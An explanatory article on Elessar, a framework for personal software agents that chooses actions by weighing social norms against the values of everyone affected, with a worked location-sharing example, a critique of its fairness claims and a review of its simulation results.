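# Elessar: Agents That Weigh Social Norms Against the Values of Everyone Affected

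## What Elessar is and the ideas it builds on

Elessar is a decision framework for personal software agents, which are programs, such as phone apps, that act for one person but whose actions also affect others. Nirav Ajmeri, Hui Guo, Pradeep Murukannaiah and Munindar Singh presented it in 2020 at AAMAS, an academic conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. Elessar is part of the research on how software should treat social norms, the everyday expectations people hold one another to, when following a norm would hurt somebody or when two norms conflict.

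When a location-sharing app posts that its user is in Times Square with his uncle, it also reveals where the uncle is. The user may enjoy the attention, but the uncle may hate it and didn't choose the app. An Elessar agent scores each available action by how well it serves the values of each person affected, then picks a compromise, which may break a norm. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) simulated societies of 580 such agents and found that this method left the worst-off person in an interaction better off than three simpler rules did, and usually improved the average outcome too.

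Elessar calls this type of software a socially intelligent personal agent, or SIPA. Each SIPA has exactly one primary user, the person whose phone it runs on. Anyone else its action affects is another stakeholder, and a decision may involve several other stakeholders or none.

### Values, norms and sanctions

The running example is an imaginary app called Gimli, which can share its user's location with everyone, friends, companions or specific people. Frank, a student, uses it. His mother Grace wants to know where he is when he travels, and his uncle Harold guards his privacy.

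Ajmeri's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, defines a value as an ideal worth pursuing, a definition taken from earlier work on norms and culture. The framework draws on the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Shalom Schwartz, who held that people in most societies share much the same values but rank them differently. Gimli deals with four values: pleasure, privacy, recognition and security.

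A value preference ranks one value over another in a given context. It is written as a pair (v₁ ≻ v₂, c), meaning "v₁ matters more than v₂ in context c". When Frank goes to Yale for a mathematics Olympiad, his preferences include (pleasure ≻ privacy, Olympiad) and (recognition ≻ privacy, Olympiad). The definition includes the context because the ranking can change with it. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, describe Charlie, a visually impaired man who puts safety above privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and sends the pictures to friends. If a trusted friend travels with him, the agent doesn't need to give up his privacy. Elessar assumes that a person's preferences are consistent within any one context, so it doesn't cover someone who ranks pleasure over privacy, privacy over security and security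 over pleasure.

Norms have a stricter form, which Singh had worked out in 2013. Each has a subject who is answerable, an object to whom the subject answers, an antecedent that brings the norm into force, and a consequent. Elessar uses two types. In a commitment, the subject owes it to the object to bring the consequent about; in a prohibition, the object forbids the subject to do so. Frank's two norms, written out this way, are:

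- Commitment (Frank, Grace, Frank is away from home, Frank shares his location with Grace)
- Prohibition (Frank, Harold, Harold is with Frank, Frank shares Harold's location publicly)

The notation shows who may complain to whom. If Frank goes silent on a trip, he lets down only Grace. A sanction is a positive or negative reaction to someone keeping or breaking a norm. In Ajmeri's examples, Grace thanks Frank for keeping her informed, and Harold scolds Frank for tagging him in a public post.

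At the Olympiad, a public post keeps the commitment to Grace and brings Frank pleasure and recognition, but somewhat reduces his privacy and security. A post to friends also keeps the commitment, but balances the same four values differently. Since both posts satisfy the norm, the norm alone isn't enough to choose between them. In Times Square, with Harold present, Gimli can follow both norms by telling only Grace.

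### Why keeping the norms is not enough

Ajmeri and colleagues call an action legitimate if it complies with the applicable norms, and they hold that a legitimate action may still be unjust. They state this more than they argue for it, but their example supplies a reason. If Harold had never thought to forbid public posts, Gimli could post his whereabouts publicly without breaking any norm, and he would lose what he cares about most. Norms protect people only where someone has already set an expectation, and even then several actions may satisfy them.

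Elessar bases its stronger standard on the political philosopher John Rawls and the maximin rule, which chooses the option under which the worst-off person does best. The rival utilitarian rule picks the option with the highest total, so it can accept a heavy loss for one person if others gain enough. For example, three friends on a trip might each get an invented score for how well they fare under each of three sharing policies.

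| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Worst-off person | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Share with friends | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Share with no one | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule picks sharing with everyone, because Ana's and Ben's gains outweigh Cleo's loss. Maximin picks sharing with friends, which lowers the total by three points but raises Cleo from 1 to 4.

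The last column matters because this work involves two similar ideas of fairness. Ajmeri and colleagues describe Rawls as an egalitarian and maximin as his rule for a fair society. Murukannaiah and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the Elessar paper, define egalitarianism as minimising disparity between people. A rule that only minimised disparity would have the three friends share with no one, although all of them would be better off sharing with friends. Maximin, by contrast, allows a gap whenever the worst-off person gains from it.

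Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, whereas Elessar applies it to a single decision by one phone. Elessar also modifies maximin by blending the largest single shortfall with the total shortfall across everyone's values, so a large enough reduction in the total can outweigh some harm to whoever loses most.

### The parts of the agent and the conflicts it must settle

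An Elessar agent has three models and a decision module. The user model records the people involved, their goals and their values. The world model describes the contexts in which the agent operates (the place, the people present and the activity) and the actions it can take. The social model contains the norms in force and the sanctions attached to them. The decision module uses all three models to choose an action.

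A decision starts when the context changes, for instance when Harold joins Frank in Times Square. The agent identifies the new context, predicts the state of the world after each possible action, looks up each person's preferences, and estimates the experience each person would have. Ajmeri and colleagues do not address how the agent senses the context and assume that it does so correctly.

Norms affect this calculation indirectly, because the agent scores a value under a given action based partly on how well the action complies with the norms and what sanctions are likely to follow. Harold's scolding therefore counts against a public post but doesn't rule it out, so the agent can break a norm when other considerations outweigh it. Ajmeri and colleagues give no formula for converting a scolding into points, so the strength of a norm depends on whoever assigns the scores.

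The decision module has to deal with three kinds of conflict.

Social norms can conflict. *Arnor* (Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2017) describes a phone user who is obliged to answer callers and, for her coworkers' sake, to keep her phone silent during meetings. If someone calls during a meeting, she has to break one of these norms.

Frank gives up some privacy every time he keeps his commitment to Grace. On a trip where privacy mattered enough to him, following that norm would conflict with his own values.

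Different people's values can conflict. Frank wants to post from Times Square, and Harold doesn't want him to. Such conflicts are common in families. In a magazine column, *Designing Ethical Personal Agents*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018) imagine a teenager who puts privacy above safety and parents who put safety first. How the agent handles the teenager's location affects all of them.

Ajmeri and colleagues overstate the gap in earlier work when they write that previous systems considered only conflicts between norms. They themselves credit Karen da Silva Figueiredo and Viviane Torres da Silva with a 2013 algorithm that detects when a norm conflicts with a value. But detecting a conflict doesn't resolve it, and Elessar adds the most when two people's values conflict.

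### Where voting comes in

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Elessar borrows from it only to collect preferences. The framework needs numbers, but people tend to have rankings rather than payoff tables, so Ajmeri and colleagues use cardinal voting, in which people rate things on a fixed numerical scale instead of ordering them. The ratings express how well each action serves each value, and users can also rate the values themselves to set how heavily each one counts.

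A ranking shows only that Harold puts privacy above pleasure, while ratings also show by how much. But using ratings requires assuming that a 4 from Harold means the same as a 4 from Frank. A user could also gain influence by giving a high weight to everything. Ajmeri mentions an alternative, cumulative voting, in which each person spreads a fixed number of points across the values. This would prevent that tactic, but the 2020 paper uses the open scale.

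Elessar combines the ratings using VIKOR, a method from operations research, the mathematical study of practical decisions. Engineers use VIKOR to choose among options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. It ranks the options by how close they are to an ideal in which every criterion is at its best. Elessar treats each value of each person as a separate criterion, so a decision involving Frank and Harold has eight criteria. Majority voting appears in the paper only as one of the rival rules in the simulations.

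### From Arnor to Elessar

The framework grew out of three years of work by the same group, and most of its terms predate its concern with fairness. Arnor, from 2017, is a method that has software developers list everyone an agent might affect, the contexts in which it would run, the norms and sanctions that apply, and the experience its actions would produce. To test it, thirty students built an app that decides whether a phone should ring, some using Arnor and others an earlier method called Xipho. Ajmeri reports that the Arnor group needed 13.3 hours on average and the Xipho group 17.7, with no significant difference in the quality of their design models. To handle clashes between norms, Ajmeri and colleagues had the developer record which norm the user preferred in which context, an approach that works for conflicts the developer has foreseen.

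The following year, *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presented Poros, in which agents handle the problem while they run. Poros is based on how people excuse themselves for breaking a norm. If Alice takes a call in a meeting and explains that her father is ill, her colleagues forgive her. They may also learn a more exact norm, that people should ignore calls in meetings unless they are urgent. A Poros agent that breaks a norm likewise reveals its context, and the other agents work out what they would have done in that situation and sanction it accordingly. In simulations where agents gave everyone's payoffs equal weight, about 82 to 83 percent of agents judged the actions they saw to comply with the norms, compared with 61 to 64 percent when agents learned from sanctions alone.

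Poros agents aim for the highest weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, and one experiment shows how much the results depend on the weights. When the agents counted their neighbours' payoffs more heavily than their own, they began to ignore calls they should have answered, putting the people nearby ahead of the callers. The average experience fell below zero, and the share of agents who saw compliance dropped to 48 percent. Ajmeri later identified a more general problem with the approach, which is that an agent that maximises the sum may still treat some people unfairly.

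Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues introduced values into this line of work in April 2018 with Ainur, a sketch presented in the conference poster *Ethics, Values, and Personal Agents*. Ainur already had the three models and the decision module that Elessar would use, but it had no stated rule for combining the values of different people. They also ran a small survey in which 33 students chose location-sharing policies, only some of whom knew which values each choice would promote or demote.

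That rule first appeared in Yumbo, Elessar's direct predecessor, from the 2019 thesis. Yumbo uses VIKOR and the same four values as Elessar, and its example is nearly the same story. In Yumbo's version, the app is called Pichu, Harold works for the National Security Agency, and he and Frank are eating at a Chicago pizzeria instead of standing in Times Square. Pichu tells only Grace. The 2020 paper changes the names, setting and numbers in the example, and adds a rule that lets the agent choose any action scoring close enough to the best.

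*New Foundations*, which appeared at the same conference as Elessar, sets out the larger research programme. Murukannaiah and colleagues object that most work on AI ethics looks at a single agent facing a dilemma, such as a self-driving car that must choose whom to hit, and leaves out the society around it. They propose studying whole systems of people, organisations and software. They distinguish an individual ethical posture, which is how one agent responds to the preferences of the people it affects, from a systemic ethical posture, which is the standard built into the system as a whole. The systemic standard might be egalitarian or utilitarian, and the people who take part need not share it. Elessar combines the two postures by building the same blend of egalitarian and utilitarian standards into every agent.

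They pose six research questions about how to represent, verify and simulate such systems, make decisions within them, learn people's values and negotiate the rules. They cite Elessar as a way to combine value preferences once an agent has them. They write that surveys asking people directly which values they prefer are "likely to be futile", citing experiments in which answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas failed to predict what the same people did in a real one. They would instead have agents learn values by watching what people do and how others react. Elessar has no such learning component and takes the ratings and weights as given, so its choice can be no better than those numbers.

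## One decision worked through: sharing a location in Times Square

Ajmeri and colleagues calculate one decision by hand, set in Times Square. Gimli can share Frank and Harold's location with everyone, with their mutual friends, or only with Grace, and it chooses the last option. The example is small enough that a reader can check every figure and change the inputs one at a time to see when the decision changes.

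### The seven steps

1. For each value of each person, the agent estimates a utility for every available action. The utility is a number for how far the action promotes that value in the present context.
2. For each value, it finds the best and worst utility that any of the actions offers.
3. It works out each action's regret on each value and adds the regrets up to get S.
4. It takes the largest of those regrets as R.
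5. It blends S and R into Q.
6. It ranks the actions three times, by S, by R and by Q, with the lowest number first.
7. It chooses the action with the lowest Q if that action beats the runner-up by a threshold h, or if it also comes first on both S and R. Otherwise it may choose any action whose Q lies within h of the lowest.

The formulas for steps 3 to 5 are:

- regret = weight × (best − utility) / (best − worst)
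- S = the sum of the regrets over all values of all people
- R = the largest single regret
- Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)

The division in the first formula puts all values on a common scale. For each value, the best available action has a regret of zero, and the worst has a regret equal to the value's weight. If all the actions score the same on a value, they all have a regret of zero for it.

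### The numbers for Frank and Harold

Ajmeri and colleagues give Harold's privacy a weight of 4, because he guards it closely, and give Frank's pleasure and recognition weights of 2 each. Everything else has a weight of 1. They set k to 0.5.

| Person and value | Weight | Everyone | Common friends | Only Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank: pleasure | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Frank: privacy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
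| Frank: recognition | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Frank: security | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Harold: pleasure | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harold: privacy | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Harold: recognition | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harold: security | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Four of the eight rows are the same across all three actions and drop out. The other four produce these regrets:

| | Everyone | Common friends | Only Grace |
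|---|---|---|---|
| Frank: pleasure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank: recognition | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank: security | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold: privacy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| S (sum) | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| R (largest) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Q | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

S ranges from 4.5 to 6 and R from 2 to 4. Sharing with everyone has the lowest S and the highest R, so its Q is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. Sharing with common friends has the worst (highest) S and R, so its Q is 1.00. Telling only Grace has the lowest R and an S of 5, so its Q is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5) / (6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.17.

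Telling only Grace is therefore best on R but not on S. In the 2019 version of the example, Ajmeri gave Harold's privacy a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. When S, R and Q are recalculated from those inputs, telling only Grace is best on all three. With the 2020 weights, the total and the largest loss lead to different choices.

### What the norms contribute

Norms affect the decision only through the utilities in step 1. No later step checks whether the chosen action follows them, though in this example it follows both of Frank's norms.

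The table barely reflects either norm, however. Harold's four utilities are the same for a public post, which breaks his prohibition, as for a post to common friends, which doesn't. Frank gets the most pleasure from the public post, so if that figure already allows for a scolding, the scolding reduces it only slightly. Grace has no rows because Gimli counts only Frank's companions as other stakeholders, so her interest could count only through Frank's numbers.

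The remaining tests are calculations from the published table, not results that Ajmeri and colleagues report. We can see an agent break a norm by holding all the utilities fixed and lowering w, the weight on Harold's privacy.

| Weight on Harold's privacy | Lowest Q | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Everyone | Posts publicly, against Harold's prohibition |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Everyone and only Grace, both 0.50 | May do either |
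| Above 3 | Only Grace | Respects the prohibition |

With w below 2, the public post has the lowest S and the lowest R, so it wins whatever k is. Harold's prohibition still applies, but his concern for privacy no longer outweighs what Frank gains. At exactly 2, R is the same for all three actions, so its part of the formula divides by zero. If that part is dropped, the public post wins on S. Between 2 and 3, the public post is best on S and worst on R, while telling only Grace is worst on S and best on R, so the two actions tie when k is 0.5. The example would have ended in a tie if Ajmeri and colleagues had kept Harold's earlier weight of 3 when they doubled two of Frank's weights.

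A moderately harsher sanction can push an Elessar agent away from compliance, because each action's regret depends on what the other actions offer. Suppose Harold's scolding halves the pleasure Frank gets from a public post, from 1.00 to 0.50, and nothing else changes. The public post is still as pleasant as any other option, so its regret on pleasure stays at zero and its S stays at 4.5. But the post to common friends now has no regret on pleasure either, so its S drops from 6 to 5. That shrinks the range of S, so telling only Grace moves from a third of the way up the range to the top, and its Q rises from 0.17 to 0.50. Telling only Grace, the compliant action, was the clear winner before the scolding, but now it ties with the forbidden public post. If the scolding is much harsher and cuts Frank's pleasure to 0.30, telling only Grace wins outright.

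### How firmly the choice holds

The result also depends on k. The public post has a Q of 1 − k, and telling only Grace has a Q of k/3. The two are equal at k = 0.75, and above that the agent posts publicly. Elessar takes VIKOR from *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004), which describes values above 0.5 as majority rule, values near 0.5 as consensus and values below 0.5 as veto. Those labels help a user understand what k does, but not which setting is fair. *Foundations of Computational Decision Analysis* (Danielson, 2023), a textbook critical of VIKOR, objects that the parameter has no clear grounding in utility theory.

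Removing the option of sharing with common friends produces a tie between the other two actions, even though that option comes last on every measure. Its high S had widened the range of S values, which made the gap in S between the other two look small. With only those two left, one has the lowest S and the other the lowest R, and each gets a Q of 0.50. When k is 0.5, any choice between two actions ends in a tie if one has the lower S and the other the lower R, however large or small the gaps.

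Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge that adding or removing an option can change VIKOR's ranking, which they find logical if the ranking is seen as a competition. They add that fixing the best and worst values in advance would avoid the effect, but that wouldn't be enough here. With the original best and worst utilities fixed, S is 4.5 for the public post and 5 for telling only Grace, but step 5 rescales S and R again, so the tie remains. A developer would also have to fix the ranges of S and R.

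Danielson treats such reversals as a sign of a deeper incoherence. Dhurkari (2022), in *MCDM Methods*, a review of multi-criteria decision-making, is more tolerant of them because people behave this way too. For example, a shopper who prefers one of three phones may switch to another of the three after seeing a fourth. This is a weaker reason to accept reversals in a method that settles a dispute between two people than in a model of how people choose, because Harold's protection shouldn't depend on whether a developer included a "common friends" button.

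The last setting is the threshold h. In VIKOR's original rule, the action with the lowest Q wins outright only if it leads the runner-up by at least 1/(J − 1), where J is the number of actions, and is also best on S or R. With three actions, the required lead is 0.5. Telling only Grace leads by 0.33, so VIKOR would return both telling only Grace and telling everyone as acceptable compromises.

Elessar changes the rule to require only one of the two conditions, but its second condition demands first place on both S and R, which telling only Grace doesn't have. Telling only Grace is therefore the unique choice if h is a third or less, but if h is larger, the agent may pick either action. Ajmeri and colleagues say that h reflects the user's attitude to risk, but give no value for it in the example. As a safeguard at this point, the original method has a human decision maker approve the final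 solution, as Opricovic and Tzeng (2007) explain in *Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods*, whereas Elessar's rule lets the phone choose.

### Whose loss is the worst?

Ajmeri and colleagues say that minimising R "ascertains fairness" and that Q conforms to Rawls's maximin doctrine. Maximin concerns the worst-off person, whereas R is the largest regret that any one person has on any one value. When the agent tells only Grace, R does not add Frank's three losses together, because the formula compares each one separately with Harold's loss.

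Adding up the numbers for each person gives a different result. The table shows each person's total regret and their weighted utility, the measure of individual experience that Ajmeri and colleagues use in their simulations.

| | Everyone | Common friends | Only Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's total regret | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Harold's total regret | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Frank's weighted utility | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
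| Harold's weighted utility | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Lowest weighted utility | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total weighted utility | 6.5 | 5 | 8 |

Telling only Grace leaves Frank with 0.5, the lowest anyone gets under any of the three actions. The minimum is 1.5 under both the public post and sharing with common friends. Rawls's fuller version of the rule breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person, and Frank does better under the public post, so maximin with this tie-break picks the public post. A version of VIKOR that sums each person's regret before taking the largest total also picks the public post, and it ranks telling only Grace last.

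Telling only Grace, however, has the highest total weighted utility, so on these figures Elessar makes the utilitarian choice and Rawls's rule would overrule Harold. Ajmeri and colleagues also write that minimising S maximises total utility, but the public post has the lowest S here. The two rankings differ because S divides by the range. Harold's privacy varies by 1.5 points and has a weight of 4, so protecting it is worth 6 points of weighted utility but only 4 in S.

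The confusion between values and people probably comes from VIKOR. In their 2007 paper, Opricovic and Tzeng describe R as the maximal regret "that an individual could have", although their formula takes the maximum over criteria. The description matches the formula if each criterion stands for a different person, but Elessar gives each person four criteria, so the two differ.

There is still a good case for R, because losing the one thing a person cares about most may be worse than several moderate losses that add up to more. Frank misses some attention on an afternoon out, while Harold can't take back a public post. A rule that sums within each person lets Frank's pleasure, recognition and security together outweigh Harold's privacy, and R prevents that. Rawls also doesn't allow economic gains to compensate for lost basic liberties, but that protection comes from his separate principle of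 equal liberty, not from maximin. R is therefore easier to defend as a limit on severe harm to any one value than as a guarantee for the worst-off person.

Ajmeri and colleagues also make a more modest claim, that Q guarantees each individual a minimum utility above the worst case, but the example doesn't support that either. One example can't show how often the guarantee fails, and a rule that fails here might still help the worst-off in most interactions, which is what their simulations measure.

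### Rawls's principle on a phone

Even a faithful maximin rule would need an argument for applying it to Frank and Harold. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), Rawls limits his principles to a society's basic structure, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, which shape people's prospects from birth in ways nobody deserves. He says the principles "may be irrelevant for the various informal conventions and customs of everyday life", a description that fits the norms in Elessar fairly well. He also excludes cases where someone divides particular goods among people known by name. He intends his principles for representative holders of social positions, and warns that intuitions about small-scale cases may be a poor guide to the basic structure.

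That restriction matters because the best-known objections to maximin involve small-scale cases. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the drug, which Harsanyi thinks is plainly wrong. Rawls can reply that his principle was never meant for doctors choosing between two patients. That reply doesn't work for Elessar, which is used for decisions at that scale. Its defence has to rest on the other half of Q, which counts the total loss.

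Another of Harsanyi's objections doesn't apply to Elessar. In his example, maximin would require someone to turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the flight there might crash. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, separates the rule for sharing things fairly from the rule for choosing under uncertainty, and says his reasons for the first don't depend on the second. Gimli treats the outcome of each action as certain, so only the rule about sharing applies.

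Rawls expected that a sound theory of the basic structure of society, suitably modified, would help with other questions of justice. The most promising modification would be to judge the app's general rule instead of each post. A rule that governs millions of phones is closer to an institution than a single decision about Frank's afternoon is, and people could ask which rule they would accept without knowing whether they would usually be in Frank's position or Harold's. Ajmeri and colleagues don't make this argument. Judging the rule would also change the standard, because a fair rule could leave Frank worst off on one afternoon if he does well enough on others.

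VIKOR has limits as a way to settle disputes. *Compromise in Cooperative Game and the VIKOR Method* (Opricović, 2009) defines a compromise as an agreement reached by mutual concessions, suited to parties of equal power but not to concerns too important to compromise. Only Frank controls the phone, and Harold may well consider his privacy too important to bargain over. The chosen action gives Harold his best available score on every value and Frank his worst on all three that vary, so it isn't a mutual concession either.

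### Comparing Frank's points with Harold's

All these sums rely on comparing Frank's ratings with Harold's. Harsanyi defends such comparisons. He says that to compare his own satisfaction with someone else's, he imagines having that person's circumstances, biology and life history, and asks how satisfied he would then be. The answer may be wrong, but people make such judgements whenever they decide which friend needs their time more.

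Elessar makes the comparison with VIKOR's formula, which scales every value so that the distance between the best and worst available action counts as one unit before weighting. This helps an engineer compare costs in dollars with distances in metres, but when the values belong to different people, it also removes information about how much is at stake. If Harold's privacy varied only from 0.50 to 0.51, his regret under a public post would still be 4. In Harsanyi's hospital, the healthy patient's decades and the cancer patient's months would each count as one unit, so with equal weights the two treatments would tie.

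The scaling resembles a procedure that Rawls criticised, which sets everyone's highest possible utility equal and does the same for the lowest. Harsanyi, who disagreed with Rawls about most of this, agreed that the procedure rests on arbitrary moral assumptions. Applying it to Frank's and Harold's personal totals gives each of them 1 for his best action and 0 for his worst. The public post then scores 1 for Frank and 0 for Harold, while telling only Grace scores 0 for Frank and 1 for Harold, so the two actions tie under both maximin and the total. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgement about whose loss is bigger, and in Elessar that judgement has to go into the weights.

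Harold and Frank supply those weights, and each has a reason to inflate his own. VIKOR doesn't usually have this problem, because the weights express the preferences of a single decision maker. If Harold's honest weight for privacy is 1.5, declaring it would lead to a public post. If he declares 4 instead, telling only Grace wins. Frank can respond by raising his weight for pleasure from 2 to 5, which makes the public post best on both S and R. If Harold then declares 6, telling only Grace wins again.

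A cap on the scale would stop the escalation but wouldn't make the men report their weights honestly. If weights can't exceed 5 and both men declare 5 for the value they care about most, all three actions have the same R. The choice then depends on S, and the agent posts publicly. Even under cumulative voting, which gives each person a fixed number of points, Harold would lose nothing by moving all his points to privacy, because his other three values are the same whatever the agent does.

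Ajmeri and colleagues recognise the wider danger that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and call it partly an unavoidable consequence of ethics. They suggest further controls, such as sanctions and a counterpart to guilt, as future work. Sanctioning exaggeration would require detecting it, but a false weight of 4 looks the same as a sincere one.

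## The simulated societies and what they showed

Ajmeri and colleagues simulated societies of 580 Gimli users to test Elessar over thousands of decisions. Each user's agent decides what to share as the user moves from place to place.

### From 58 students to 580 agents

The simulations start from a survey of 58 students in a university computer science course, 81 percent of them men. The students first rated how comfortable they were with having personal information online and how much trouble it had caused or might cause them. Ajmeri and colleagues used these ratings to sort the students into cautious people, who dislike sharing, casual people, who don't mind it, and conscientious people, who decide case by case.

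The students then chose sharing policies for eight places: a graduation ceremony, a conference talk, a library, an airport, a mountain hike at night, a hurricane, a bar entered with a fake ID and a drug rehabilitation centre. For each place they gave separate answers for being alone, with a colleague, with a friend, with a relative or in a crowd. They could share with everyone, friends, companions or no one. They answered twice, and the second time the researchers told them which values sharing would promote or demote.

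Ajmeri and colleagues don't report how much this information changed the answers. In *Designing Ethical Personal Agents*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues describe an earlier pilot with 33 students and the same eight places. They found a significant change in only two places, the night hike and the hurricane. In both, sharing promotes safety but reduces privacy, and the students generally preferred safety. The researchers called their sample "small and biased".

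In the questionnaire, which Ajmeri reprints in the 2019 thesis, the students had to imagine being a graduate student named Aron, pick the "correct" policy for each situation, and guess when a combination seemed unrealistic. The 2020 paper doesn't mention these instructions. Some students may have chosen what seemed proper for Aron instead of what they would want themselves.

The students chose policies, but Elessar needs a number for each value. Ajmeri and colleagues set those numbers themselves to reflect each student's preferences, so the simulations don't test the framework's proposed rating procedure. They publish the table for one student, who would share with no one at a conference with co-workers. That student gets a privacy utility of 1 if the agent shares with no one and 0.5 if it shares with companions. A person's experience is their weighted utility, as in the Times Square example.

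The agents choose policies using the same preferences that determine the scores. The simulations therefore measure how well each rule works when the agent has perfect information about everyone's preferences, which no real phone would have.

Ajmeri and colleagues gave each student's answers to ten agents and linked the agents in a small-world network, where most ties join people in tight clusters and a few reach across the society. Linked people were family, friends or co-workers with equal probability, and unlinked people were strangers. At every step, each person moved at random to another of the eight places, and their agent picked a policy. Each simulation lasted 2,000 steps, and the researchers ran each setting three times.

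### The rules and the measures

Elessar had three rivals:

- The primary-user rule follows only the preferences of the phone's owner. Ajmeri and colleagues say that location sharing on social networks works this way today.
- The most restrictive rule picks the policy that reveals least, among those that the people involved prefer.
- The majority rule picks the policy that the most people prefer.

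Social experience is the average utility across the society. Best and worst experience are the highest and lowest utility anyone gets in a single interaction. Fairness is one divided by the gap between the best and worst experience that people accumulate over a period, here 100 steps. Higher is better on all four measures.

### Results in the mixed society

The first society has the same mix of privacy attitudes as the 58 students.

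| Rule | Social experience | Best experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar scores highest on every measure except best experience, where the majority rule leads by 0.004. In social experience, Elessar leads the majority rule by only 0.029 points, or about 2 percent. The gain for the worst-off person is much larger. Elessar's score for worst experience is 0.57 points higher than its closest rival, the primary-user rule, and almost a full point higher than the most restrictive rule.

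In the Times Square example, Elessar chose the action with the lowest individual utility, so it matters that the rule usually does better. But these figures are averages, and Elessar may still leave the worst-off person worse off in some interactions than a rival would. Ajmeri and colleagues don't report how often that happens. Their claim that the method guarantees each individual a minimum is therefore unproven.

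The most restrictive rule left the worst-off person worse off than any other rule did. It is meant to avoid harm, but withholding a location can also be harmful. For example, the student in the published table wants everyone to know their location when stuck in a hurricane with family, but under this rule a single companion who prefers secrecy would prevent that.

The fairness column adds little to the others. Dividing 1 by the difference between the best and worst experience in each row gives 0.275, 0.241, 0.216 and 0.236. This calculation comes within 0.01 of the published fairness score for every rule in all four societies that Ajmeri and colleagues simulated. Best experience barely changes from rule to rule, so Elessar's lead on fairness mostly repeats its lead on worst experience.

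The close match is also odd because fairness is supposed to use accumulated experience. If people move at random, their good and bad moments should partly cancel out over 100 steps, so an average over the period should show a narrower gap than a single interaction. A sum should be on a different scale. A measure that clearly followed individuals over time would show whether the same people keep losing, which is what someone like Harold would most want to know.

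### Cautious, conscientious and casual societies

Students in a computer science course may not have typical attitudes to privacy. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore built three more societies from the same survey data, each dominated by one of the three attitudes.

| Rule | Cautious: social | Cautious: worst | Conscientious: social | Conscientious: worst | Casual: social | Casual: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
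| Elessar | 1.253 | −0.704 | 1.304 | −0.464 | 1.383 | −0.667 |
| Primary user only | 1.150 | −1.066 | 1.217 | −1.211 | 1.331 | −1.030 |
| Most restrictive | 0.929 | −1.793 | 1.085 | −1.415 | 1.229 | −1.378 |
| Majority | 1.200 | −1.270 | 1.277 | −0.857 | 1.387 | −0.921 |

Elessar has the highest worst experience and the highest fairness in all three societies. Its fairness scores are 0.283, 0.302 and 0.270, against 0.261, 0.267 and 0.250 for the best rival in each. It also has the highest social experience in the cautious and conscientious societies, but in the casual society the majority rule scores slightly higher, at 1.387 to 1.383. Elessar does not have the highest best experience in any society, and in the casual society it comes last on that measure, though only by 0.008.

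Elessar's advantage over the best rival for the worst-off person is smaller in societies where people share an attitude (0.25 to 0.39 points) than in the mixed society (0.57). A plausible reason is that people who share an attitude disagree less, so there is less for a compromise to resolve.

### What the significance tests can show

Ajmeri and colleagues report that Elessar's leads are statistically significant, with p-values below 0.01. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two rules performed the same. In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues give two reasons why a low p-value means little in a simulation. Researchers can make the p-value as small as they like by running the program for longer. They also already know that the rules differ, because they programmed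 them differently, so the only open question is by how much.

White and colleagues illustrate this with a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed that its modellers ran 8,000 times. A significance test gave an extremely small p-value for a change in how the lobsters hunt, but the modellers concluded from the output that the change hardly mattered. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026), which proposes a stopping point for repeated simulation runs, also rejects significance testing as a way to interpret them.

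White and colleagues recommend judging the size of the difference instead. Ajmeri and colleagues report an effect size, Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the comparison group. They call their effects large because Δ exceeds 0.8. The 0.029-point lead over the majority rule exceeds that threshold only if the standard deviation is below about 0.036. Individual experiences in that society range from below −1 to above 3, so the standard deviation must describe how much the society's average fluctuates over time, not how much individual experiences differ. The lead is large compared with that fluctuation, but it is only about 2 percent of the average.

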